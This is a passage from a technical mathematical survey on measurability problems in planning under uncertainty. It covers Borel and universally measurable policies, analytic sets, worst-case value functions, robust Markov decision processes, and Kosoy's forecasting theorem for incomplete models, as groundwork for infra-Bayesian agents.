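A second technique keeps the points and changes the topology. Any Borel function on a Polish space becomes continuous under some finer Polish topology with the same Borel sets. Suppose a payoff is 1 when the temperature is above 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. Cutting the line at 20 gives two pieces, (−∞, 20] and (20, ∞). Each piece is Polish, so their disjoint union is too, and the payoff is constant on each piece and therefore continuous. For a general function f, the construction makes the set {x : p < f(x) < q} open for all rational p and q. There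 are countably many such sets, and countably many Polish refinements of a topology generate another Polish topology.

The same argument works for countably many functions at once, so it can cover all the payoffs and likelihoods in a given problem. It does not extend to all Borel functions on an uncountable space, because every one-point set would then be open and the space would no longer be separable.

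Refining the topology offers a way around infra-Bayesianism's restriction to continuous likelihoods. Once we separate 20 from the readings above it, the agent can update on the event "the temperature is above 20 degrees". But the readings 20.1, 20.01, 20.001, … no longer converge. A compact metric space always loses its compactness when its topology becomes strictly finer. If the agent knows only that the temperature is between 0 and 40 degrees, its credal set is compact in the usual topology but not in the new one. Compactness now requires a bound on the probability of readings just above 20, much as it required a bound on the probability of large counts.

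Lipschitz bounds can also fail. Under a complete metric for the new topology, states just above 20 can be very far apart, so a next-state distribution that used to change slowly with the current state may now change quickly. As with binary digits, no machine can always decide from approximations which side of the cut a reading is on.

### One step of planning without a good Borel policy

Dropping topology creates a difficulty of its own, which appears in a problem with only one decision. Let r₁, r₂, … list the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The state is an infinite bit string z, whose nth bit indicates whether rₙ belongs to a set M_z. The agent sees z and names an infinite sequence of rationals. It gets a reward of 1 if the sequence is strictly decreasing and every term is in M_z, and 0 otherwise.

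Let B be the set of state-action pairs in which the action wins. B is Borel, because winning means satisfying countably many conditions, each involving finitely many bits and terms. The projection D of B is the set of states in which some action wins, which are the strings z for which M_z contains an infinite decreasing sequence. D is not Borel, by a classical theorem of descriptive set theory. By Kuratowski's theorem, we can recode states and actions as numbers in [0,1], which turns B into a Borel subset of the unit square whose projection is not Borel.

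In *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, Light (2023) presents the problem in this form and credits it to David Blackwell. The reward is the indicator of B, and the optimal value in state s is the supremum of that indicator over all actions. This value is 1 if s is in D and 0 otherwise, so it is not a Borel function of s.

No Borel policy is near-optimal in every state either. Suppose a Borel policy λ came within 1/2 of the optimal value everywhere. Since rewards are 0 or 1, λ would win in every state in D, so D would be the set of states s for which (s, λ(s)) is in B. That set is Borel because s ↦ (s, λ(s)) is a Borel map, which contradicts the fact that D is not Borel. Randomising does not help, because the probability of winning would be a Borel function of the state that is at least 1/2 on D and 0 elsewhere, so D would again be Borel.

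Every deterministic Borel policy loses in uncountably many winnable states. The policy wins on a Borel subset of D, and D is not Borel, so the winnable states where it loses form a non-Borel set, which must be uncountable. This set is also analytic, and every uncountable analytic set contains a copy of {0,1}^N. We can therefore put a distribution on it that gives each single state probability zero. Under this distribution the policy has value 0, while the optimal value is 1 in every state of the set.

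Blackwell and Ralph Strauch proved in the 1960s that, for every distribution p of the initial state and every ε > 0, some Borel policy is within ε of optimal with probability 1 under p. The choice of policy may depend on p, and every Borel policy does badly under some initial distribution. The theorem is enough for a Bayesian agent with a single prior, but worst-case planning over a credal set needs one policy that does well under many distributions.

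Continuous observations alone do not cause this failure. If the agent has finitely or countably many actions, D is Borel because it is a countable union of Borel sets, one for each action. This remains true over an infinite horizon with discounted, bounded rewards, since each step of the calculation gives a Borel function and these functions converge uniformly.

Without discounting, the optimal cost can fail to be Borel even when there are only countably many actions. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2013) describes an example due to Strauch that amounts to playing the same game one rational at a time. Each choice must be in M_z and smaller than the previous one. Valid choices cost 0, and the first invalid one costs 1 and ends the game. The optimal total cost is 0 on D and 1 elsewhere, so it is not a Borel function of z. If M_z is {1/2,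 2/3, 3/4, …}, the agent can make any finite number of valid choices by starting high enough, but must eventually make an invalid one. With a discount factor below 1, it could make the cost of that choice as small as it liked by delaying it, and the optimal cost would be Borel.

### Analytic sets and universally measurable policies

Dynamic programming works backwards from the last decision. In Bertsekas's two-stage example, the agent takes an action u₀ in state x₀, moves to a random state x₁, takes a second action u₁ and incurs a cost g(x₁, u₁). The lowest cost from x₁ is J₁(x₁), the infimum of g(x₁, u₁) over u₁, and the agent chooses u₀ to minimise the expectation of J₁. This calculation gives the optimal cost if J₁ has an integral and some measurable rule for choosing u₁ comes within ε of the infimum in every state. If x₁ can take only countably many values, the integral is a sum and every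 rule is measurable. In general, J₁ may fail to be Borel even when g is, as happens in the game above when winning has a cost of −1.

The solution is to enlarge the class of admissible functions. An analytic set is the image of a Borel set under a Borel map, so every projection of a Borel set, including D, is analytic. Countable unions, countable intersections and projections of analytic sets are also analytic, but complements may not be. Every analytic set is universally measurable, so every distribution assigns D a probability.

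A cost function g is lower semianalytic if the set where g < c is analytic for every number c. J₁, the infimum of g over actions, is below c exactly when some action has a cost below c, so the set where J₁ < c is the projection of the set where g < c. Minimising over actions therefore preserves the property, as do taking expectations under a Borel kernel and adding the cost of the current step. A reward function is upper semianalytic if the set where it exceeds c is analytic for every c. *Borel selection of dominating hyperplanes* (2026) notes that a function with both properties is Borel. The two classes differ outside the Borel functions, which becomes a problem when an opponent maximises the cost that the agent minimises.

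The policy comes from the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem. If A is an analytic subset of the product of two Polish spaces, the theorem gives a function φ on the projection of A onto the first space such that (x, φ(x)) is in A for every x in that projection. φ is measurable with respect to the sigma-algebra generated by the analytic sets, so it is universally measurable.

In the game with rationals, we can describe such a function directly. The agent looks through the list r₁, r₂, … for the first member of M_z from which an infinite decreasing sequence in M_z starts. It names that number, then looks for the first smaller one with the same property, and so on. This policy wins in every state in D. Each decision depends on whether z lies in certain analytic sets, so the policy is universally measurable. The proof of the theorem uses the same kind of search. A nonempty analytic set is a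 continuous image of the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers, and for each x we choose the smallest possible first term, then the smallest possible second term, and so on. The theorem does not provide an algorithm, because no finite computation on z can determine whether an infinite decreasing sequence exists.

Blackwell, David Freedman and Michael Orkin based a theory of planning on analytic sets, but as Yu and Bertsekas recount, it still did not always provide a simple nonrandomised policy that was near-optimal everywhere. In 1978 Shreve and Bertsekas introduced universally measurable policies, and *Universally Measurable Policies in Dynamic Programming* shows that these recover the basic results in their strongest form. One advantage is that the composition of two universally measurable functions is universally measurable, so the agent can apply one such rule to the output of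 another. For every ε > 0, the agent can also choose actions in a universally measurable way that attains the minimum wherever one exists and comes within ε of the infimum wherever it is finite.

Light reduces the argument for discounted rewards to two conditions on a class of bounded measurable functions. First, if a function in the class gives the value of the next state, the best value, as a function of the current state, must also be in the class. Second, for every c > 0, some measurable rule must come within c of that best value in every state. With discount factor β, each step multiplies the distance between two candidate value functions by at most β, so repeating it leads to a unique solution. A rule that loses at most ε(1 − β) at each step loses at most ε(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = ε in total. Bounded Borel functions fail the first condition because of the game, while bounded upper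 semianalytic functions meet both.

Allowing universally measurable policies as well as Borel ones changes little for an agent with a fixed prior. Yu points out that a universally measurable function agrees with a Borel one except on a set of probability zero. If the problem has an admissible Borel policy, then for each initial distribution, Borel policies can produce every distribution over histories that universally measurable policies can. The extra policies are useful only when a single policy must be near-optimal from every initial state.

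### When Borel policies are enough

The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem guarantees a Borel selector under stronger conditions. Suppose the actions form a Polish space and each state x has a nonempty closed set F(x) of acceptable actions. Suppose also that, for every open set U of actions, the states x for which F(x) intersects U form a Borel set. Then there is a Borel function that assigns to every state x an action in F(x).

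The construction of the selector uses a countable dense list of actions. Stage n picks the first action on the list that is within 2^(−n) of F(x) and within 4·2^(−n) of the previous pick. Some action always qualifies, because the previous pick was within 2·2^(−n) of a point of F(x), and the list has members arbitrarily close to that point. Each stage involves only countably many Borel conditions on x. The picks form a Cauchy sequence, which converges because the space is complete, and the limit is in F(x) because F(x) is closed.

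In the game with rationals, the winning actions for each state form a closed set, since the first mistake in a losing sequence appears after finitely many terms. The theorem still does not apply, because the states with at least one winning action form D and so the measurability condition fails.

The condition holds if the set of actions is a compact metric space and the reward is continuous in the state and action. The optimal actions in each state then form a nonempty closed set. A compact set K contains an optimal action exactly when the best reward in K equals the best reward overall, and both are continuous functions of the state. Every open set of actions is a countable union of compact sets, so the theorem gives a Borel policy that is exactly optimal in every state.

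Constraints on actions can leave an agent with no admissible Borel policy, even before it tries to optimise. Blackwell found a problem in which every state has an admissible action and the admissible state-action pairs form a Borel set, but no Borel policy obeys the constraint. Yu and Bertsekas list several conditions that rule this out for Borel constraints. For example, an admissible Borel policy exists if the admissible actions in each state form a countable set or a countable union of compact sets.

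These results also depend on the state space being standard Borel. In *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, Burgess and Maitra (1992) construct a function f from a separable metric space to a compact one. The graph of f is a Borel set, but f is not Borel. If f(x) is the only admissible action in state x, the only policy is not Borel. They also use f to build a one-day problem that has an optimal action in every state but no Borel way to choose one. No such f exists on a standard Borel space. There, the set of points that f maps into a Borel set C is analytic because it is the projection of a Borel part of the graph. Its complement is analytic for the same reason, and an analytic set whose complement is also analytic is Borel.

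### Algorithms and long-run costs

Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, can fail in the universally measurable theory. It computes a policy's expected cost in each state, then finds a better policy by choosing the best action in each state, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. The cost of a universally measurable policy is universally measurable but may not be lower semianalytic. Minimising over actions can then produce a function with no integral, so that no measurable policy achieves the improvement. Yu and Bertsekas cite an example by Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin in which a single improvement step produces a function that is not even Lebesgue measurable.

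Value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the optimal cost, avoids this problem because its estimates remain lower semianalytic. Yu and Bertsekas combine the two methods. At each step, the agent can follow the current policy or stop and pay the current estimate of the optimal cost. It can follow the policy only on a Borel set of states where the policy agrees with a Borel policy, which keeps every function lower semianalytic. For discounted problems with bounded costs, the estimates converge to the optimal cost even if the policies do not improve at every step.

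Without discounting, value iteration can fail for other reasons. In the sequential game, if the first estimate is zero, the estimate after k updates is also zero whenever M_z has at least k members. It therefore stays at zero for {1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …}, where the true cost is 1. Yu and Bertsekas prove that, for nonnegative costs, value iteration converges if the first estimate is at least the optimal cost and at most a fixed multiple of it. In this game, any such estimate must be zero exactly where the optimal cost is zero, so finding one is as hard as identifying D.

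Long-run average costs are harder to optimize than discounted ones because successive estimates aren't guaranteed to approach each other. The usual method is to solve discounted problems and let the discount factor tend to 1, using compactness and continuity to justify the limit. Yu (2019), in *On Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces and an Average Cost Criterion*, replaces these assumptions with a bound on the transition probabilities. For certain sets of actions in each state, there must be a finite measure ν such that the probability of any event after any of those actions is at most the event's ν-measure. By Egoroff's theorem, a sequence of functions that converges at every point converges uniformly outside a set of arbitrarily small ν-measure, which therefore also has small probability after any of those actions.

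If the next state is the action plus Gaussian noise, and the action lies between −1 and 1, such a measure ν exists, because all the possible densities lie below a single integrable function. If the next state is exactly the action, no such measure exists, because ν would have to give every point between −1 and 1 a measure of at least 1. Noise can thus partly replace the continuity assumed elsewhere, and the costs and dynamics may be discontinuous. *Average Cost Optimality Inequality for Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (Yu, 2020) applies the method to an inventory problem.

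*Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (Yu, 2021) shows that the optimal average cost is lower semianalytic under general conditions that make average costs well defined. Near-optimal policies also exist, but they may have to randomise and remember the initial state. Even with countably many states and finitely many actions, there are examples in which no policy that depends only on the time and the current state is near-optimal everywhere.

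In 2022 Yu extended these results to criteria that depend on the whole distribution of histories, such as the average of the worst 5% of long-run costs. The method optimises directly over the distributions on histories that policies can produce, which form an analytic set. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) also uses semianalytic functions, for an objective that combines present rewards with future value through a formula from economics, the constant-elasticity aggregator.

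### Planning with beliefs

So far the agent has seen the state, but most learning agents see only observations that depend on it. The standard approach treats the agent's belief as the new state. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) defines the belief at time t as the conditional distribution of the hidden state given all observations and actions so far. Bayes' rule gives a measurable map from the old belief, the action and the new observation to the new belief. Since the observation is random, each belief and action determine a distribution over next beliefs, and these distributions form a kernel on the space of beliefs. The cost of an action is its expected cost under the current belief.

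The probability distributions on a standard Borel space also form a standard Borel space, so the belief problem has the same form as the original problem. Papers usually define events in the belief space through weak convergence, but the maps that send a belief to the probability it gives a fixed Borel set generate the same events. The choice of topology on the hidden states therefore doesn't affect these events. According to *Information-theoretic multi-time-scale partially observable systems with inspiration from leukemia treatment* (2022), an optimal policy for the belief problem, if one exists, yields an optimal policy for the original problem.

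A Bayesian agent learning about its environment is a special case in which the hidden state includes an unknown, unchanging environment. Suppose a bird can pull a lever that releases seeds with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The bird's belief is the probability b that the lever is good. Under this belief, a pull releases seeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8b, and if it does, the belief becomes 0.9b/(0.1 + 0.8b).

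*Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) points out that the belief space is uncountable even when the hidden states, observations and actions are all finite, so an agent with a 12-bit thermometer may still face a planning problem on a continuum. This partly weakens the argument that finite sensors make measurability irrelevant. Suppose the bird starts with b = 1/2. Each release of seeds multiplies the odds that the lever is good by 9, and each failure divides them by 9, so only countably many beliefs can occur, and planning from that prior needs no measurable selection. The continuum matters if the bird wants a plan for every possible prior. With real-valued observations, even a single prior can lead to uncountably many beliefs.

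Topology becomes useful again when the agent needs an exact optimum or a finite approximation. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces* assumes compact action spaces, bounded continuous costs and a weakly continuous kernel on beliefs. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) notes that if the original cost is bounded and continuous, so is the expected cost as a function of the belief and action.

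Yu's 2022 paper handles hidden states using distributions on histories, without turning beliefs into states. For bounded costs and a range of average-cost and risk criteria, it proves that, for every ε > 0, some universally measurable policy is within ε of optimal for every initial distribution. This policy takes the initial distribution as an input, so it gives a separate near-optimal plan for each prior. An agent with a credal set still has to find one plan for all the distributions in the set.

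## Measurability when the agent plans for the worst case

An agent that plans for the worst case finds the lowest expected reward for each action over the distributions in its credal set, then chooses the action for which this value is highest. Minimising or maximising alone preserves enough measurability for planning. When one follows the other, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether the resulting value function is always measurable.

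### Two optimisations in a row

We can treat the worst case as the move of an opponent, nature. Let r(s, a, p) be the reward when the agent takes action a in state s and nature chooses p, and suppose r is a Borel function of all three. An expected-utility maximiser faces a single known p, so the states where its optimal value exceeds a number c form an analytic set, which is universally measurable.

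A worst-case agent first needs f(s, a), the infimum of r(s, a, p) over nature's choices p. Minimising over p preserves lower semianalyticity, so f is lower semianalytic. The same holds when nature makes several consecutive moves.

The agent then takes the supremum V(s) of f(s, a) over its actions. V(s) exceeds c exactly when some action has f(s, a) > c, so the set of states where V > c is the projection of the set of pairs where f > c. This set of pairs is coanalytic because its complement, where f ≤ c, is analytic. Projections of analytic sets are analytic, but the projection of a coanalytic set can be more complicated than any analytic or coanalytic set. Yu treats the same problem with the signs reversed, for a controller that minimises cost while an opponent maximises it.

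Adding one move to the earlier game with rational numbers shows the difficulty. Let states and actions be infinite bit strings, and let a fixed Borel rule assign a set M(z, a) of rationals to each state z and action a. After the agent acts, nature chooses an infinite sequence of rationals. The agent gets 0 if the sequence is strictly decreasing and lies in M(z, a), and 1 otherwise. An action a is safe in state z if M(z, a) contains no infinite strictly decreasing sequence, and V(z) is 1 if z has a safe action and 0 otherwise. By a classical theorem, every coanalytic set of pairs (z, a) is the set of pairs with a safe in z for some Borel rule, so the set of states with a safe action can be the projection of any coanalytic set of pairs.

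Kurt Gödel's work implies that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent with the existence of a coanalytic subset of the unit square whose projection to one side is not universally measurable, as Nowak notes in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces*.

Suppose that the set D of states with a safe action is of this kind. Then the probability of D is undefined under some distribution μ over states. If an agent must act one step earlier and its next state has distribution μ, it has no expected value to maximise.

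The agent also cannot find a good policy for the last step. Under any universally measurable policy, the states where the agent picks a safe action form a universally measurable subset of D. If the rest of D had probability zero under μ, then D would differ from a measurable set only by a negligible one and would therefore have a probability, which it does not. So every such policy fails to pick a safe action on a part of D that is not negligible. An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed prior does not have this problem because, by Blackwell and Strauch's theorem, it has a Borel policy that is near-optimal with probability 1.

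### What the axioms leave open

A different axiom, analytic determinacy, removes the problem. It concerns games in which two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever and the set of sequences that win for the first player belongs to the algebra generated by the analytic sets. The axiom states that one of the players has a winning strategy in every such game, and it implies that every projection of a coanalytic set is universally measurable. The standard axioms, ZFC, can therefore neither prove nor refute that all these projections are universally measurable.

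Assuming analytic determinacy, Yu proves that the optimal worst-case value is universally measurable for a class of control problems on standard Borel spaces, and that for every ε > 0 some universally measurable policy is within ε of optimal in every state. The selection step uses a theorem of Motokiti Kondô. If a set is a projection of a coanalytic set, then one point can be chosen from each of its nonempty vertical sections so that the graph of the choice is also a projection of a coanalytic set.

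The result also needs two conditions on the interaction. First, the agent must observe only the states that follow from nature's moves, not the moves themselves. Second, for any fixed agent policy, a set of observable histories with probability zero under one strategy of nature must have probability zero under all of them. The second condition holds, for instance, if nature shifts the mean of the next state and Gaussian noise then spreads the state over the whole line. It fails for the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0", because nature can make the first free bit certainly 0 or certainly 1.

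Yu explains why Borel policies are usually not enough when the second condition fails. With a single environment, one can turn a universally measurable policy into a Borel one by accepting worse performance on histories of probability zero, but an opponent can respond by making those histories likely.

The difficulty already appears in single-stage games. In *Measurability of the value of a parametrized game* (2016), Prikry and Sudderth study two-person zero-sum games whose payoffs depend measurably on a parameter, and ask whether the upper value also depends measurably on it. The upper value is what the maximising player can get when the opponent must commit to a mixed strategy first, so it is an infimum of suprema. According to Yu, they too assumed that projections of coanalytic sets are universally measurable.

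Non-measurable values are unlikely to arise in applications. If analytic determinacy is consistent with ZFC, then ZFC cannot prove, for any particular Borel problem, that its value is not universally measurable. But ZFC also cannot prove that every worst-case problem on standard Borel spaces has a measurable value, so a theory that stays within ZFC needs an extra hypothesis on the agent's or nature's choices to guarantee measurability.

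### Restricting one side

If the agent has only countably many actions, V is a supremum of countably many lower semianalytic functions. The set where V ≤ c is then a countable intersection of analytic sets, so V is lower semianalytic, like f. To find a policy, the agent can go through its list of actions and take the first one within ε of the supremum, and this rule is universally measurable. Expectations under Borel kernels also preserve lower semianalytic functions, so if nature's possible choices form an analytic set, the calculation can continue backwards through any number of steps. The set-theoretic problem therefore does not arise for an agent that chooses from finitely many actions but observes real numbers, provided that nature can choose afresh at every step.

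Allowing such an agent to randomise does not change this. For bounded rewards, a small change in the mixing probabilities causes a small change in the worst-case value, so the agent can restrict itself to rational probabilities. The same argument works for any separable space of actions if f is continuous in the action, because the supremum over a countable dense set then equals the supremum over all actions. A proof in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) also relies on countability. It ranks the positions of a game, and a position's rank exceeds κ exactly when one player has a move after which every reply leaves a rank of at least κ. Quantifying over the replies preserves measurability because there are countably many of them.

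Nowak instead restricts nature's choices and allows the agent's actions to come from a general Borel set. In each state, nature chooses from a nonempty compact set. The reward is lower semicontinuous in nature's choice, so when a sequence of choices converges, the reward at the limit is at most the lower limit of the rewards along the sequence. The probability of each event at the next step is continuous in nature's choice. The two players move simultaneously and may randomise. For bounded, discounted rewards, the game has a value, which is upper semianalytic. Nature has an optimal universally measurable strategy, and for every ε > 0 the agent has a universally measurable strategy within ε of optimal. Both strategies depend only on the current state.

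The proof approximates the reward from below by functions that are continuous in nature's choice. For each approximation, nature can restrict itself to a countable dense set of choices, given by countably many Borel functions of the state. A countable infimum preserves upper semianalytic functions, and compactness ensures that the infima of the approximations converge to the infimum of the reward. The final step, taking the supremum over the agent's choices, also preserves upper semianalytic functions. Nowak also notes that without semicontinuity, it is consistent with the usual axioms that the value is not universally measurable.

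Requiring the probability of every event to vary continuously with nature's choice is demanding. The condition fails if nature can choose the next temperature exactly, because the probability that the temperature is above 20 degrees jumps from 0 to 1 as nature's choice passes 20. It holds if nature chooses only the mean of a Gaussian distribution.

The method goes back to results about a single optimiser. In *Measurable Selections of Extrema*, Brown and Purves (1973) proved that optimal choices can be made measurably under suitable conditions. They also gave an example in which no Borel function minimises the posterior risk of a statistical decision. In *Universally Measurable Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Nowak extended one of their selection theorems from a minimum to a minimax.

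The restriction on nature is also enough for some rewards that no finite part of the history determines. In *Borel Stochastic Games With Limsup Payoff*, Maitra and Sudderth (1990) consider an agent whose payoff is the upper limit of a bounded utility u(xₙ) along the sequence of states. They require compact choices for nature and the same continuity of transition probabilities, and they let u be upper semianalytic. The game then has an upper semianalytic value, and both players have universally measurable ε-optimal strategies for every ε > 0. They obtain the value by repeating a one-day game infinitely often and then continuing transfinitely, and they prove measurability using the theory of inductive definitions.

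With countably many states and finite action sets, much less regularity is needed. *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, by Maitra and Sudderth, presents a theorem of Donald Martin that covers every bounded Borel payoff on infinite histories. Maitra and Sudderth also dropped the continuity conditions for general spaces but, as Yu notes, did so by allowing finitely additive probabilities. An agent then has a value for every problem, but it may hold the odd beliefs that finite additivity permits.

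### Continuity on both sides

Analytic sets don't arise if everything varies continuously. Suppose that the reward is continuous and that nature's set of choices K(s, a) is compact, nonempty, and varies continuously with s and a in the Hausdorff metric. Then, by Berge's theorem, the minimum reward over K(s, a) is continuous in s and a.

To see why, let (sₙ, aₙ) converge to (s, a), and let pₙ be a worst choice in K(sₙ, aₙ). By compactness, a subsequence of the pₙ converges to some p in K(s, a), so the limit of the minima along that subsequence can't be lower than the minimum over K(s, a). The limit can't be higher either, because choices in K(sₙ, aₙ) come arbitrarily close to the worst choice in K(s, a).

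If the agent's set of actions is also compact, the same theorem shows that the maximum over actions is continuous in s. As with a single known environment, some Borel policy then picks a best action in every state. Nowak states the result for discounted games in which the action spaces are compact metric spaces, the sets of admissible actions vary continuously with the state, the reward is bounded and continuous, and the next-state distribution is weakly continuous in the state and both actions. In these games, the value is bounded and continuous, and both players have optimal Borel strategies that depend only on the current state.

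Weak continuity lets nature choose the next temperature exactly, since distributions concentrated at nearby points are weakly close. But the reward can no longer include a fixed fine for exceeding 20 degrees, because the fine is discontinuous. Refining the topology to make it continuous would destroy the compactness that Berge's theorem requires. Compact action sets are convenient but not necessary here. *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) gives conditions under which values are continuous even when the action sets are not compact and the payoffs are unbounded.

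Mathematical finance uses a weaker condition, that the pairs of a history and an admissible model form an analytic set. Nutz and van Handel (2013), in *Constructing Sublinear Expectations on Path Space*, use it to define conditional worst-case expectations that are consistent over time. The sets of admissible models must also contain the conditional distributions of their members, and any model that follows one member up to some time and others afterwards. An analytic set is enough here because the theory has no actions to choose, so the only optimisation at each time is over models.

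In *Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models*, Bouchard and Nutz (2015) consider a trader who wants the cheapest strategy that covers a payment under every admissible model. Its cost is a minimum over strategies of a worst case over models, but a duality theorem rewrites it as a single supremum over probability measures under which prices have no expected gain or loss. The cost is therefore upper semianalytic. The duality relies on the trader's gains being linear in the number of shares held, a structure that an agent with arbitrary actions lacks.

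Work on robust decision processes therefore tends to assume continuity. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2022) allows Borel states and actions and unbounded costs, and nature moves after seeing the agent's action. Both sides have optimal deterministic policies under continuity, compactness and integrability conditions. *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) gives each state and action a compact set of next-state distributions that varies continuously, and uses Berge's theorem to solve the infinite-horizon problem one step at a time.

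### Forecasting with incomplete models

Three years before infra-Bayesianism, *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proved a learning theorem for sets of distributions with continuous observations. The learner is a forecaster and takes no actions. At time n it receives an observation from a compact Polish space Oₙ, which may vary with n. An incomplete model is a convex set of distributions on infinite histories. The forecaster is a measurable rule that maps each finite history to a distribution on the infinite histories that begin with it.

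The theorem shows that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge to every model in the collection that contains the true distribution μ. For each such model M, the distance between the forecast and M updated on the history so far tends to 0 with μ-probability 1. The environment may otherwise be arbitrarily complex, and may even react to the forecasts.

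Suppose observations are bits, and each odd-numbered bit repeats the one before it. The forecaster need not learn anything about the even-numbered bits, but for any fixed k, the probability it gives to a match k pairs ahead tends to 1. Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and a model that requires each to have probability at least 0.1 at every step. Any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time meets this requirement.

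Kosoy uses a new distance on infinite histories at each step, which can magnify differences in the near future. A fixed distance would make the theorem trivial, because histories that share a long beginning would all be close together, and so would any distributions over them. The choice of distances determines how far ahead the forecast has to be reliable.

The other definition concerns updating. With finitely many possible observations, the updated model is the closure of the set of conditional distributions of the members of M. With a continuum, each conditional distribution is determined only outside a set of histories of probability zero, and when M is uncountable, this set can be different for each member. The theorem therefore applies to any rule Mₙ that has a closed graph and assigns each history a convex set, provided that for each member of M, the assigned set contains the member's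 conditional distribution for almost every history under that member. The rule that assigns the set of all distributions to every history qualifies, but convergence to that set is trivial, so the strength of the result depends on finding small updated sets.

### The market construction

The forecast acts as the price in a betting market. A bet is a continuous function β(μ, x) of the forecast μ and the history x. The gambler who places it receives β(μ, x) minus the expectation of β(μ, ·) under μ, so every bet is fair if the history is distributed according to μ.

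The first step is to show that for every bet there is a forecast under which the gambler cannot profit. A forecast μ has this property if it puts all its probability on histories where β(μ, ·) is highest, since the gambler's payoff is then never positive. For each μ, let K(μ) be the set of distributions concentrated on the maximisers of β(μ, ·). These sets are nonempty and convex, and the graph of K is closed, so the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem gives a μ in K(μ).

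For example, suppose a gambler's bet on a coin toss pays β = 0.6 − μ(heads) if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. When μ(heads) is below 0.6, heads maximises β, so K contains only the distribution that gives heads probability 1. When μ(heads) is above 0.6, K contains only the distribution that gives tails probability 1. At exactly 0.6 the bet is zero and K contains every distribution, so μ(heads) = 0.6 is a fixed point. If the gambler instead switched abruptly from buying one unit below 0.6 to selling one unit at 0.6 and above, there would be no fixed point, which is why bets must be continuous in the forecast.

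A single forecaster faces countably many gamblers, so Kosoy combines them into one. For each gambler, Kosoy scales down the bets so that losses never exceed a budget b, and combines the versions for b = 1, 2, 3, … with weights 1/b³. Combining the resulting gamblers with weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, … gives one gambler whose losses never exceed π⁴/36. A forecast that prevents this combined gambler from profiting also prevents any original gambler with bounded losses from making an unbounded profit.

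Each incomplete model has its own gambler for each tolerance ε. If the forecast is at distance d > ε from the updated model, the Hahn–Banach theorem provides a function whose expectation under every member of the model exceeds its expectation under the forecast by more than (d − ε)d/2. Betting on this function has a positive expected profit whenever the model is true. A continuous selection theorem lets us choose the bet so that it depends continuously on the forecast.

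The gambler bets only while its earlier bets are nearly settled, so it never has too much at stake at once. If the model is true, its expected profit is at least a fixed fraction of its stakes. A martingale argument shows that, with probability 1, its losses are bounded, and its profit is unbounded if its total stakes are infinite. The market rules out unbounded profit, so the total stakes are finite. The gambler therefore eventually bets at every step, and its expected profits tend to 0. This is possible only if the distance from the forecast to the model falls to ε or less in the limit. Applying this with ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … shows that the forecast converges to the model.

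### Where selection enters

The market needs a measurable rule that assigns a forecast to every history and bet, and the fixed-point theorem does not provide one. To get such a rule from the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, one must show that for every open set of forecasts, the pairs of history and bet with a suitable forecast in that set form a Borel set. The suitable triples of history, bet and forecast form a closed set, and the space of forecasts is compact, so projecting a closed part of this set along that space gives a closed set. An open set of forecasts is a countable union of closed sets, so the corresponding pairs also form a countable union of closed sets. This union is Borel, and the theorem then gives a Borel rule.

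Measurability is harder to prove for the gamblers. A gambler needs some bet that is good enough for every forecast and every member of the updated model. The same combination of "some" and "every" makes it hard to show that the maximin value is measurable, and in general it would again require projecting a coanalytic set. Here, compactness simplifies the "every" part. A bet fails if it is not good enough for some distribution, so the pairs of a history and a failing bet form a projection along a compact space of distributions. This projection is a countable union of closed sets, so the pairs of a history and a good enough bet form a Borel set.

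The remaining step is to project this Borel set along the space of bets, which is infinite-dimensional and not compact. The projection is analytic but may not be Borel. Kosoy therefore uses the universally measurable sets as the events for finite histories, and selects the gambler's bet with the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, which also works with this larger sigma-algebra. The forecaster depends on those bets, so it is also universally measurable.

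The proof does not work for unbounded counts. Suppose the next observation is a natural number, and a gambler's bet at count n equals the probability that the forecast gives to counts smaller than n. This bet is bounded and continuous. Its expectation under the forecast is the probability that the first of two independent draws is smaller than the second, which is at most 1/2. But for large enough n the bet is above 0.9, so the gambler gains at least 0.4. If nature picks such a count at every step, the gambler's profit grows without bound, whatever the forecaster does. A model that limits the average count would prevent nature from doing this reliably, so the theorem might extend to such models, but the proof would have to restrict the gamblers' bets.

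## Whether policies over continuous observations form a usable space

Kosoy's forecaster takes no actions, so the theorem about it needs no space of policies. An infra-Bayesian agent does act. Each of its hypotheses is a belief function, which assigns to every policy π an inframeasure on the histories that π can produce. Comparing the inframeasures assigned to similar policies requires a topology on the set of policies, and defining a probability distribution over policies requires a sigma-algebra on that set.

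The infra-Bayesian posts on belief functions assume that policies are deterministic and that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. A later reworking of the theory lets the hidden states of the world form any Polish space, but it keeps the sets of actions and observations finite.

Suppose an agent reads a pressure gauge that shows a number from 0 to 1, then opens or shuts a valve. It loses 1 if the valve is open when the reading is above 0.7, or shut when the reading is 0.7 or below, and loses nothing otherwise. For a single reading, a deterministic policy is a function from [0,1] to the set {open, shut}. The best policy is the threshold rule, which shuts the valve exactly when the reading is above 0.7.

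### Countably many readings

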